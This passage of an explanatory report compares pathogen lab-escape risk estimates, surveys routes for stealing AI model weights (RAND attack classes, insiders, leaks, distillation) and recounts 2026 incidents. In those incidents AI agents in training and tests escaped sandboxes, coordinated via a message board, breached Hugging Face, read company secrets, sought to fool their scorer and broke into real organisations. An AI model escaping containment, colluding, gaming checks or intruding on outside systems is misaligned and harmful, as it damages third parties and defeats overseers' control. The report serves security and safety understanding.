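| Chance of an infection per laboratory-year | 0.2% | 0.2% |
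| Chance that an infection starts a pandemic | 5% | 60% |
| **Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year** | **0.01%** | **0.12%** |
| Share of the world infected | 24% | 38% |
| Share of those infected who die | 1% | 60% |
| **Deaths in the pandemic** | **17 million** | **1.6 billion** |
| **Expected deaths per laboratory-year** | **1,700** | **1.9 million** |

(The paper originally gave a range of 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths, which does not follow from its inputs. Lipsitch and Inglesby later corrected it.)

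Based on the NIAID data, each full-time worker-year carries a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of causing a pandemic and roughly 10,000 to 10 million expected deaths.

The high estimate of expected deaths is more than 1,000 times the low one. Uncertainty about how deadly the virus would be accounts for a factor of 60, and uncertainty about the chance that an infection starts a pandemic accounts for a factor of 12. Only the 0.2% figure comes from the accident record, so better reporting of accidents would not narrow the range much.

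Lipsitch and Inglesby gave reasons why their estimate might be too high or too low. The risk could be lower because most of this research takes place in laboratories with stricter precautions than ordinary BSL-3, and because a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. It could be higher because the 0.2% is a minimum and because some countries have weaker safety standards than the United States.

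A research programme involves many laboratory-years. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, calculated that ten laboratories working for ten years would have nearly a 20% chance of at least one infection. Klotz (2019) counted at least fourteen institutions worldwide that had created bird influenza viruses able to spread through the air.

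### Fouchier's reply

Fouchier objected that the calculation used the average record of many laboratories and ignored the precautions in his own. His staff handled the viruses through gloves built into airtight cabinets and always worked in pairs when handling animals. Staff were vaccinated against H5N1, and after any possible exposure they took antiviral drugs and had to go into quarantine. He adjusted the estimate for each precaution.

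| Adjustment | Divides the risk by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Chance of infection, per worker per year* | | |
| No infections with viruses in 70,000 person-years | (starting point) | 1 in 70,000 |
| Airtight cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | 1 in 700,000 |
| Vaccination | 3 | 1 in 2 million |
| Antiviral drugs | 5 | 1 in 10 million |
| *Chance that an infection spreads* | | |
| Estimate from earlier studies | (starting point) | 5% to 60% |
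| Treated workers give off less virus | 100 | 0.05% to 0.6% |
| Quarantine | 100 | 0.0005% to 0.006% |
| The virus spreads less easily than pandemic influenza | 2 | 0.00025% to 0.003% |

He multiplied the two final results, allowed for ten workers, and estimated that an infection would spread beyond the laboratory less than once in 33 billion years. He pointed out that the Earth is only about 5 billion years old.

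For a single laboratory, Fouchier's estimate is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. He put the chance of infection 2,000 times lower and the chance that an infection spreads 20,000 times lower. He also thought their death toll unrealistic, partly because people with mild H5N1 rarely see a doctor and so are missing from the statistics, but he did not offer his own figure.

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed almost every adjustment, beginning with the starting rate. Fouchier had left bacterial infections out of the numerator but kept bacteriology laboratories in the denominator. He had also treated zero infections as proof that the rate was below one in the number of years observed. By a standard statistical rule, when an event has not occurred in a given number of years, its true rate could plausibly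 be as high as three divided by that number. With zero infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the rate could be as high as 0.15%, close to the 0.2% that Fouchier was trying to replace. The correct denominator would include only BSL-3 virology laboratories, which would make it smaller and the upper limit higher.

Lipsitch and Inglesby called Fouchier's factor of 10 for better facilities and his factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. Fouchier had acknowledged that nobody knew exactly how effective the individual measures were, though he considered his figures conservative. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated that vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, rather than 100 times, and only if somebody noticed the infection in time. They also accused him of counting some protection twice, since many of the workers behind the 0.2% figure already had vaccines and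 prompt treatment.

Their most important objection was that a single mistake can defeat all the precautions. In the CDC's 2014 mix-ups involving anthrax, H5N1 and Ebola, the people who received the samples had no reason to put on protective equipment, take antiviral drugs or go into quarantine. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (2019) similarly noted that Fouchier had mostly discussed mechanical systems, while people cause a large share of incidents.

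This is a serious problem for the figure of 33 billion years, which can only be right if every other way out of the laboratory is at least as unlikely. If somebody sent out the wrong tube and started an outbreak even once in a million years, that route alone would be 33,000 times more likely than the one Fouchier calculated. His precautions surely make the laboratory safer than average, and Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a proper assessment should give some credit for them, but nobody had measured how much they reduce the risk. When another critic challenged his figures, Fouchier complained in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015) that the critic had not justified any alternative adjustment for the safety measures either, and called this the key challenge in the debate.

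They also disagreed about what the ferret experiments had shown. Fouchier argued that a virus adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well in people. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that the experiments were supposed to help predict which viruses could cause a human pandemic, so if the results did not carry over to people, much of the benefit would disappear along with the risk. They recalled that Fouchier had once called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". He had since pointed out that no ferret died after catching H5N1 through the air. But only six ferrets caught it that way, and a virus with a fatality rate as high as 46% could plausibly have killed none of them.

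### A simulated escape

The two estimates differ mostly in what happens after a worker catches the virus. Merler and colleagues had already simulated this for an influenza escape in the Netherlands. They built an artificial population from census data, with realistic households, schools and workplaces, and infected one worker at a high-security laboratory in a densely populated area. They ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of assumptions.

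The simulated authorities had no vaccines or drugs. Once they linked the first cases to the laboratory, which normally took three days, they closed it and quarantined the workers' households. They then traced the contacts of each known case and closed 90% of schools within 30 kilometres for three weeks. Merler and colleagues considered an outbreak contained if it ended within five months with fewer than 1,000 cases.

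The results depended heavily on the reproduction number, or R0, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. Without any intervention, some escapes died out, but the chance of an outbreak rose from about 25% at an R0 of 1.1 to more than 80% at an R0 above 2. With the full set of measures, the chance stayed below 10% as long as R0 was below 1.5. R0 estimates range from 1.2 to 1.6 for the 2009 influenza pandemic and start at about 1.8 for the 1918 pandemic.

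When containment succeeded, it was usually easy. Typically, only three people caught the virus and the authorities traced two of them. At an R0 of 1.2, they could take up to 30 days to respond and still probably succeed if they found more than 60% of infected close contacts. At an R0 above 1.5, they had to find at least that share and respond within three to five days.

The main danger was that the laboratory worker and their family would have no obvious symptoms, so the virus could reach strangers before anyone suspected an accident. With an R0 above 1.5, the virus spread undetected in this way in up to 5% of simulation runs when the authorities could detect 60% of infected close contacts, and in up to 15% when they could detect 40%. In these undetected epidemics, about half the population eventually caught the virus.

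These results are hard to reconcile with Fouchier's calculation, which reduced the chance of spread by a factor of 10,000 to account for treatment and quarantine. His staff were vaccinated and more closely monitored than the simulated workers, which should help, but quarantine does nothing about an infection that nobody has noticed. *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape* (Klotz, 2015) cited the 5% to 15% range as the chance of a pandemic. That range is the chance that an epidemic goes undetected, so the total risk should also include outbreaks that the authorities notice but fail to stop.

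The risk of an outbreak also depended on the laboratory's location. For viruses with an R0 below 1.5, an outbreak could be three to four times as likely in Paris as in Rotterdam, and three to five times as likely in London as in rural Wales. Merler and colleagues recommended building new high-security laboratories in rural areas where possible.

The simulation also helps explain why the SARS escapes of 2003 and 2004 were easier to contain than an influenza escape would be. SARS can take up to ten days to cause symptoms, which gives authorities time to trace contacts, and people without symptoms rarely pass it on. Influenza takes a day or two, and up to half of infections may come from people without symptoms.

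### Frequent small accidents and one rare disaster

Blacksell and colleagues found eight deaths from laboratory infections in more than 20 years, whereas Lipsitch and Inglesby's method gives at least 1,700 expected deaths for a single laboratory-year of research on transmissible H5N1. Both could be right, because almost all the expected harm comes from escapes that start a pandemic, which most laboratories will never experience. On the low estimate, one laboratory-year in 10,000 would lead to a pandemic, which would kill 17 million people.

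The harm from real accidents is skewed in the same way, on a smaller scale. The Lanzhou leak alone infected 34 times as many people as all the laboratory infections that Blacksell and colleagues counted.

This makes a good safety record less reassuring than it looks. None of the eleven infected American workers passed on their infection, but with so few cases the chance of passing it on could be as high as about one in four. None had caught a virus, so their cases are very weak evidence about influenza. It would take about 3,000 laboratory-years of this specific research without a pandemic to be reasonably confident that the chance of one was below 0.1% per laboratory-year. Fourteen laboratories would need more than 200 years to reach that total.

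Fouchier argued that nature is the greater threat, since influenza pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. But if each laboratory had a 0.1% chance per year of causing a pandemic, fourteen laboratories working continuously would cause one about every 70 years, which would add substantially to the natural risk. At 0.01%, they would cause one about every 700 years.

There have been so few pandemics that reclassifying a single case can greatly change estimates of how often research accidents cause them. Manheim and Lewis list the 1977 influenza as an accident. Fouchier, responding to similar claims, said that nobody knows what happened in 1977 and that one cannot conclude that the virus escaped from a high-security laboratory. Research accidents have caused two, one or no pandemics in the past 50 years, depending on who is right about the 1977 influenza and COVID-19.

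## How model weights can leave a laboratory

Weights leave a laboratory as a copy of a computer file. The original stays where it was, so the developer may never learn of the leak unless it notices the copying.

### Where the weights are

During a training run, the weights sit in the memory of thousands of chips, and software regularly saves checkpoints to storage. Staff then load copies onto other machines to test the model. Once customers start using it, the developer runs more copies on many servers, often in several data centres, some of which may belong to a cloud company.

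The servers that run a model have to stay online for customers, and *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that this limits how far a company can isolate them. Customers only send in questions and get answers back, so they don't need to copy the weights, and neither do most employees. The people who can copy them are mainly those who run training, modify models or manage storage.

AI models increasingly work alongside laboratory employees. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that internal models and the employees who use them often have access to training systems, security controls and model weights.

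A laboratory may also hold versions of a model without safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. This model can find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Anthropic was using it internally by 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, when it gave access to a small group of cybersecurity partners. During training, the company also kept "helpful only" versions, which lack the usual safeguards, and used one to test how much the model could help people with virology. A thief who took that version would not have to remove any refusal training.

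Delaney and colleagues think that outsiders would find an unreleased model about as hard to steal as a public one, and possibly harder. A public model has to run on many customer-facing servers, while an unreleased one can stay on fewer machines. This reasoning doesn't apply to insiders, who may already have access to both.

### Why an expensive file is cheap to copy

RAND cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). At that price, $78 million would have paid for more than 11 trillion words of output.

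A thief skips the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, because more employees need to know it and it takes up far less space. The thief may also be able to work it out from the weights.

Leading models took up terabytes in 2024. A two-terabyte file fits on a portable drive, and an ordinary one-gigabit connection could send it out in under five hours. That is little effort compared with months of training, but the transfer may take long enough for somebody to notice. RAND therefore counted file size as an advantage for defenders and expected the advantage to grow as models got bigger.

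Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work that produced a 2023 interim report, was more worried about future models than about those that existed then. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, he called it "eminently plausible" that models would matter greatly to national security within two years. His forecast has held up well. By April 2026 Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview from general release because of how it could help hackers.

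### Who might try

RAND sorted attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, one for each of its security levels.

| Class | Roughly equivalent to | Time | Budget | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
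| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 people with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million | Many intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, for their highest priorities |

The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so a skilled criminal group that sends the same crude attack to thousands of companies is running a class 1 or 2 operation. RAND estimates that a leading state can run more than 100 class 4 operations a year, but only a handful of class 5 operations.

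The budgets leave out what an attacker has already built. An intelligence agency can reuse tools it spent decades developing at little extra cost, so adding up the price of each tool would make a state attack look more expensive than it is.

Insiders fit awkwardly in RAND's class 3, which also includes criminal gangs. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a gang, but already has access that the gang would have to gain. RAND grouped the two because protecting against either takes a similar investment, although the protections only partly overlap.

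### The main routes

RAND listed 38 attack methods in nine categories, after a literature search and interviews with 32 experts. Attackers had already used most of these methods, though usually to steal something other than an AI model.

The most familiar route is to break in over a network. An attacker might exploit a software flaw or trick an employee into revealing a password, then move step by step towards the weights. The experts scored the feasibility of each method for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Tricking employees scored 3 even for amateurs and 5 for organised criminals.

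For these scores, the experts imagined an average technology company with basic security and counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker never reached them. A laboratory with strong security should do better, but many attackers can each try many times.

Attackers can also look for a less protected copy of the weights. If a researcher puts a checkpoint on a less secure machine for a quick experiment, a thief can steal it from there without breaking into the company's main storage. Finding a less secure copy of sensitive data scored 2 for amateurs and 5 for intelligence agencies.

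An insider may not need to break in. Outsiders can bribe or blackmail an employee, or get someone of their own hired. RAND's experts disagreed about many methods, but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. Delaney and colleagues add that powerful internal models increase this risk because they help a malicious employee do more damage and are themselves worth stealing. They also consider whether a misaligned model might copy its own weights out of the laboratory.

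A laboratory has to trust its suppliers and partners as well as its own staff. It uses cloud services, purchased equipment, contractors and a great deal of outside software, and an attacker who compromises one of these may reach the laboratory through it. The danger is more direct if a partner has its own copy of the weights, because the laboratory then depends on the partner's security and the honesty of the partner's staff.

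Some methods require physical access, such as a visitor connecting a device to a computer or a thief entering a data centre. RAND included armed break-ins and military takeovers, but it mostly assumed that a foreign state would try to steal the weights secretly. It warned that a company would find its weights much harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services were prepared to use force or hacking against it.

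Weights can also get out by mistake. RAND studied deliberate theft and listed misconfigured systems because attackers look for them. But an employee who accidentally makes a storage folder public has published the weights without any attacker's help. The closest parallel among the pathogen escapes is the CDC's 2014 anthrax incident, when staff sent out live bacteria that they thought were dead.

States can use some attack methods that criminals cannot. Eight of the 38 methods were probably infeasible for the first three classes of attacker but feasible for at least one of the top two. Experts agreed much less about what the top two classes could do, and they were also unsure about attacks specific to AI systems. RAND argued that this uncertainty should itself worry anyone who wants firm assurances of security.

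### Known leaks and thefts

In February 2023 Meta announced a model called LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted the full weights on an internet forum. Copies spread through file-sharing networks, and Meta had no way to get them back.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded an unusually capable model to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, confirmed that it was a version of an older Mistral model, leaked by an employee of a customer with early access.

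RAND reported "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a top model leaking irreversibly, citing press reports on LLaMA and Mistral. Both developers had deliberately given the weights to outsiders. The cases therefore show that weights shared with even a selected group can quickly become public, but not how well a laboratory can protect a model that it keeps to itself.

Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models, and so did not get the weights. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and, the company believed, was a private individual without ties to a foreign government. The public learned of the intrusion in July 2024, when the New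 York Times reported it.

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023 while secretly working with technology companies in China. The files described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs its AI models. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, though the charges did not involve model weights.

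### What the lack of confirmed thefts means

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. In the best-known security incident of 2026, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face and also reached OpenAI's own systems. There, the models got access to hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026). "Secrets" usually means data such as passwords and access keys, which could help someone get to weights.

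Model weights may have been stolen without the theft being detected or disclosed. RAND noted that most hacking campaigns by states and similarly capable groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. OpenAI's silence in 2023 suggests that companies do not always disclose breaches either.

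Outsiders have little means of checking how well a laboratory protects its model weights. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information. They want independent auditors to examine confidential records, including those on security against theft.

The absence of known cases is better evidence against past thefts by vandals and gangs than against thefts by intelligence agencies. If a criminal had stolen a leading model and published it, as happened with LLaMA, people would probably have recognised it. A thief who sold copies widely would also have risked exposure. A state that ran a stolen model quietly on its own computers could go unnoticed for much longer.

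Specialists evidently take the second possibility seriously. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts in government, industry and research to rank possible improvements in AI security. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the most important. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that sell AI security services, but the ranking came from an outside panel.

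### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions and trains a weaker model to imitate the answers. Companies often use this method legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, but distilling a rival's model without permission is disputed.

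Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign.

That September, two American security agencies and the FBI also publicly warned about distillation by Chinese companies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named those four companies as well as StepFun and Z.AI, and thought the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation. They said companies reached American models through resellers that hide the customer's identity, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. They also said Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model.

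Later that month, Anthropic attributed distillation campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories. An Alibaba campaign involved 151 million exchanges, about nine times as many as the three February campaigns combined, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026) reported on 30 September that OpenAI had also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

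Chinese replies have focused on America's motives. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, published in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and pointed out that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that the technique is widespread, so his argument is not an answer to the more specific charge that companies used false accounts to get around its rules. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reported that China also warned of countermeasures if the United States tried to hold back its AI models.

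It is harder to establish how much the Chinese companies gained. The American agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, and inferred this partly from the scale of the campaigns. But the number of exchanges does not show how much of a finished model's ability came from them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that neither the agencies nor Anthropic had measured how important distillation was to China's AI sector as a whole.

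Some of the agencies' details also look unreliable. They listed GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek had copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025, and GPT-5 came out that August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but then their dates for the copying are wrong.

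Even successful distillation is only a partial leak. The copier gets the original model's answers rather than its weights, and still needs a reasonably good model of its own and the computing power to train it. The new model learns mainly from answers to the questions the copier chose to ask. Because distillation requires access to those answers, a company cannot use it on a model that a rival uses only internally unless an insider or intruder helps.

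Anthropic argued that distilled models, which are trained on another model's answers, are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and could spread dangerous abilities. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible. If Claude refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the copier gets no explanation to train on, but may still get thousands of good answers about programming or scientific reasoning. A model trained on those answers could become more useful to a criminal without learning when to refuse.

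The campaigns are also weak evidence that Alibaba and Moonshot did not have stolen copies of Claude's weights. If either company had the weights, it could generate as many answers as it liked on its own computers and would have little reason to send millions of questions through false accounts. The campaigns do not show whether a Chinese intelligence agency has the weights and has chosen not to share them.

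### Stealing the methods

A laboratory's methods can be as valuable as its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier work to "algorithmic insights", new techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Examples include a better way to select training data and a trick for running a finished model faster.

Methods are harder to protect than weights because they can be small enough for an employee to memorize, while a terabyte of weights has to leave through a network or on a device. Participants in RAND's workshop warned that even a major discovery could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. They rated the routes that rely on people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states.

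The OpenAI intrusion and the Ding case were both partial leaks, although Ding's files were mostly about the computers used for AI rather than the models. The recipient of a partial leak still has to build something. Stolen weights work as soon as the thief loads them onto suitable machines, whereas a stolen training method is useful only to someone who has the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, or who can sell it to a company that does.

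A well-equipped rival may need to steal only a laboratory's training methods, not its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, a rival that stole a year's worth of advances could get the same result with roughly a third of the computing power. It could also reuse the methods for its next model, whereas stolen weights would gradually become outdated.

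Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, is one technique that a rival could have stolen before researchers published it. The rival would have had no new model to run immediately, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards. The advantage would have lasted only until publication, when everyone else could use the technique too. Other laboratories often discover the same methods independently, and some stolen ideas give an advantage for only a few weeks.

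## How models in training and testing have reached outside systems

Laboratories train and test models by giving them tasks to do on a computer. Each attempt uses an agent, a running copy of the model that can use tools such as a command line. A large test may launch tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute each found that some of their agents had been acting on other people's systems.

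### Early signs at OpenAI

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not plan to release. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward. Many of the training sandboxes were supposed to have no internet access and no way to communicate with one another. But they shared a service from which agents could install software, and that service could reach the internet.

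The incident began with tasks that OpenAI had made impossible by mistake, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not open. It tried to get out through a software service and failed, but left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent, which also lacked a file it needed, left a note there asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes the next day and added their own, using the service as a message board. By 26 May, some agents had reached the internet, partly by using information they had found on the service.

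On the same day, agents in other training runs, which had limited web access, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public. The agents used them to create pages on the site. OpenAI found no link between this and the July attack, which came more than six weeks later. It was still a containment failure, because OpenAI's models were using strangers' accounts on another company's system.

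Staff noticed some of this. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board, along with other instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led the on-call staff to a hacking test called ExploitGym, whose agents were using the software service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. Investigators found the next day that the agents had gained administrator control of it. The investigators took the service offline, removed the shared password, blocked the route the agents had used and rebuilt the service. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, the leaders of the response still did not know about the message board or understand its importance, even though the on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier.

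### The attack on Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. A model that succeeds obtains a secret piece of text, called a flag, and submits it as proof.

The test ran without the filters that normally block hacking, and without the standing instructions and automatic reviewer that restrain OpenAI's commercial products. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but did not use them on this test.

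Most of the activity came from one internal-only model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. Some of its training took place while the message board and unintended internet access were available. Agents regained internet access minutes into 8 July and had a new message board later that day. They got past their restrictions by exploiting flaws in shared software, and some tried to hide their cheating from the test's automatic scorer.

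Agents stuck on their tasks guessed that Hugging Face might host something useful. On 10 July one of them found 14 working sets of Hugging Face credentials in public data and posted them on the board. On 11 July agents obtained more credentials from Hugging Face's own servers and began running commands there. In under 13 hours they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines. The intrusion ended on 13 July.

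By then, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They had also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. Along the way, they stored files in a stranger's account at another company and broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal. Modal said its platform was not compromised.

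Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. It had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an AI agent system was responsible, but did not know which model, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data had been affected.

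OpenAI's agents were meanwhile attacking its own research systems. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a group of machines, partly by using keys and code that earlier agents had left behind. An alert went off at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43 the agents were reading 956 stored secrets, and at 17:37 staff began to stop the test. (Three minutes earlier, an agent had solved its assigned task in the intended way.)

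The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. In August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

There is no evidence that any model weights left OpenAI. The technical report's list of what the agents took includes no weights, but the report does not explicitly rule out a weight leak. A clear statement would have been useful, because the agents reached many of the company's secrets. OpenAI locked down the weights of the models involved soon after the discovery.

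### What METR and Redwood Research found

OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at the company and studied about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the message board. About 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Greenblatt (2026), the team's member from Redwood, estimated in a summary with the same title that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity.

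OpenAI mostly describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but the investigators gave a more specific motive. Greenblatt recounts that the agents had a method of working out the flag for any task within four hours. However, they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. According to METR, they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

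OpenAI acknowledges that the attack did nothing to improve the agents' scores. Its version of the scorer did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had. Because they already had the answers, keeping those answers off the internet would not have been enough to prevent the attack.

Working together, the agents could do things that none of them could have done alone. One agent assigned tasks to hundreds of others. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents could also talk each other out of their doubts. One wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. But some agents that found the board refused to take part, and one wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical".

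The investigation covered almost nothing before 7 July and nothing after 13 July, so it left out the training runs in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems. Greenblatt adds that the team was not asked to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how far the security breach went. For those matters, the public still depends largely on OpenAI's account, which the company checked with outside advisers.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR said that nothing important to its conclusions had been removed except where it noted otherwise. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. It relied on AI agents for much of the analysis because there was so much material, and it warned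 that the agents were often unreliable. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore approximate.

### Whether the attack could have been stopped

The agents were skilled but easy to detect. They set off security alerts, crashed a service that OpenAI's researchers relied on and left tens of thousands of messages. Hugging Face noticed them within days. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans rather than the automatic scorer.

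OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by investigating the message board in May, ending the test on 27 June, or keeping it switched off after the crash in July until somebody understood what the agents had been doing. None of these steps required a new technique. OpenAI agrees that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signs.

OpenAI also estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring since the attack and knew what behaviour to look for. After the attack, OpenAI also reran the hacking test with the instructions and software from one of its products, and the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. These results are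 preliminary, but they suggest that the missing safeguards mattered a great deal.

The Hugging Face attack is unlikely to have been a publicity stunt to show how powerful the models were, although some people suspected this of such incidents, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. Hugging Face found and announced the intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to its own models, and OpenAI's account includes several embarrassing mistakes by its staff.

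### Claude on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. The company began the review on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had been able to contact two of the three, and neither had noticed the break-in.

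Each test took place in an environment built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic's instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to break out of the environment to reach the internet.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as serious.

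| Model | What went wrong with the task | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | Took administrator control of an outsider's machine and read one person's information | It used up its computing allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not complete the task on the intended target, and a real company had almost the same name | Broke into the real company and copied user data; in one run, it also deleted an account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, it lost access |
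| Claude Mythos 5 | It found instructions to install a piece of software that did not exist | Published malicious software under that name, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application | It recognised that the company was real and stopped |

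The Mythos 5 case worried Anthropic most. The model spent much of the run trying to open an account at PyPI, the public library from which most people install Python software. At one point it looked for money to buy a phone number so it could register. PyPI removed the malicious software within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 affected systems belonged to security companies that install new software to check it, so the harm was smaller than it might have been.

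### Whether Claude thought it was in a simulation

Anthropic initially described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had been told it was offline, and it repeatedly wrote that what it saw was simulated. In September the company said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in a way that justifies carrying on, and partly to recklessness.

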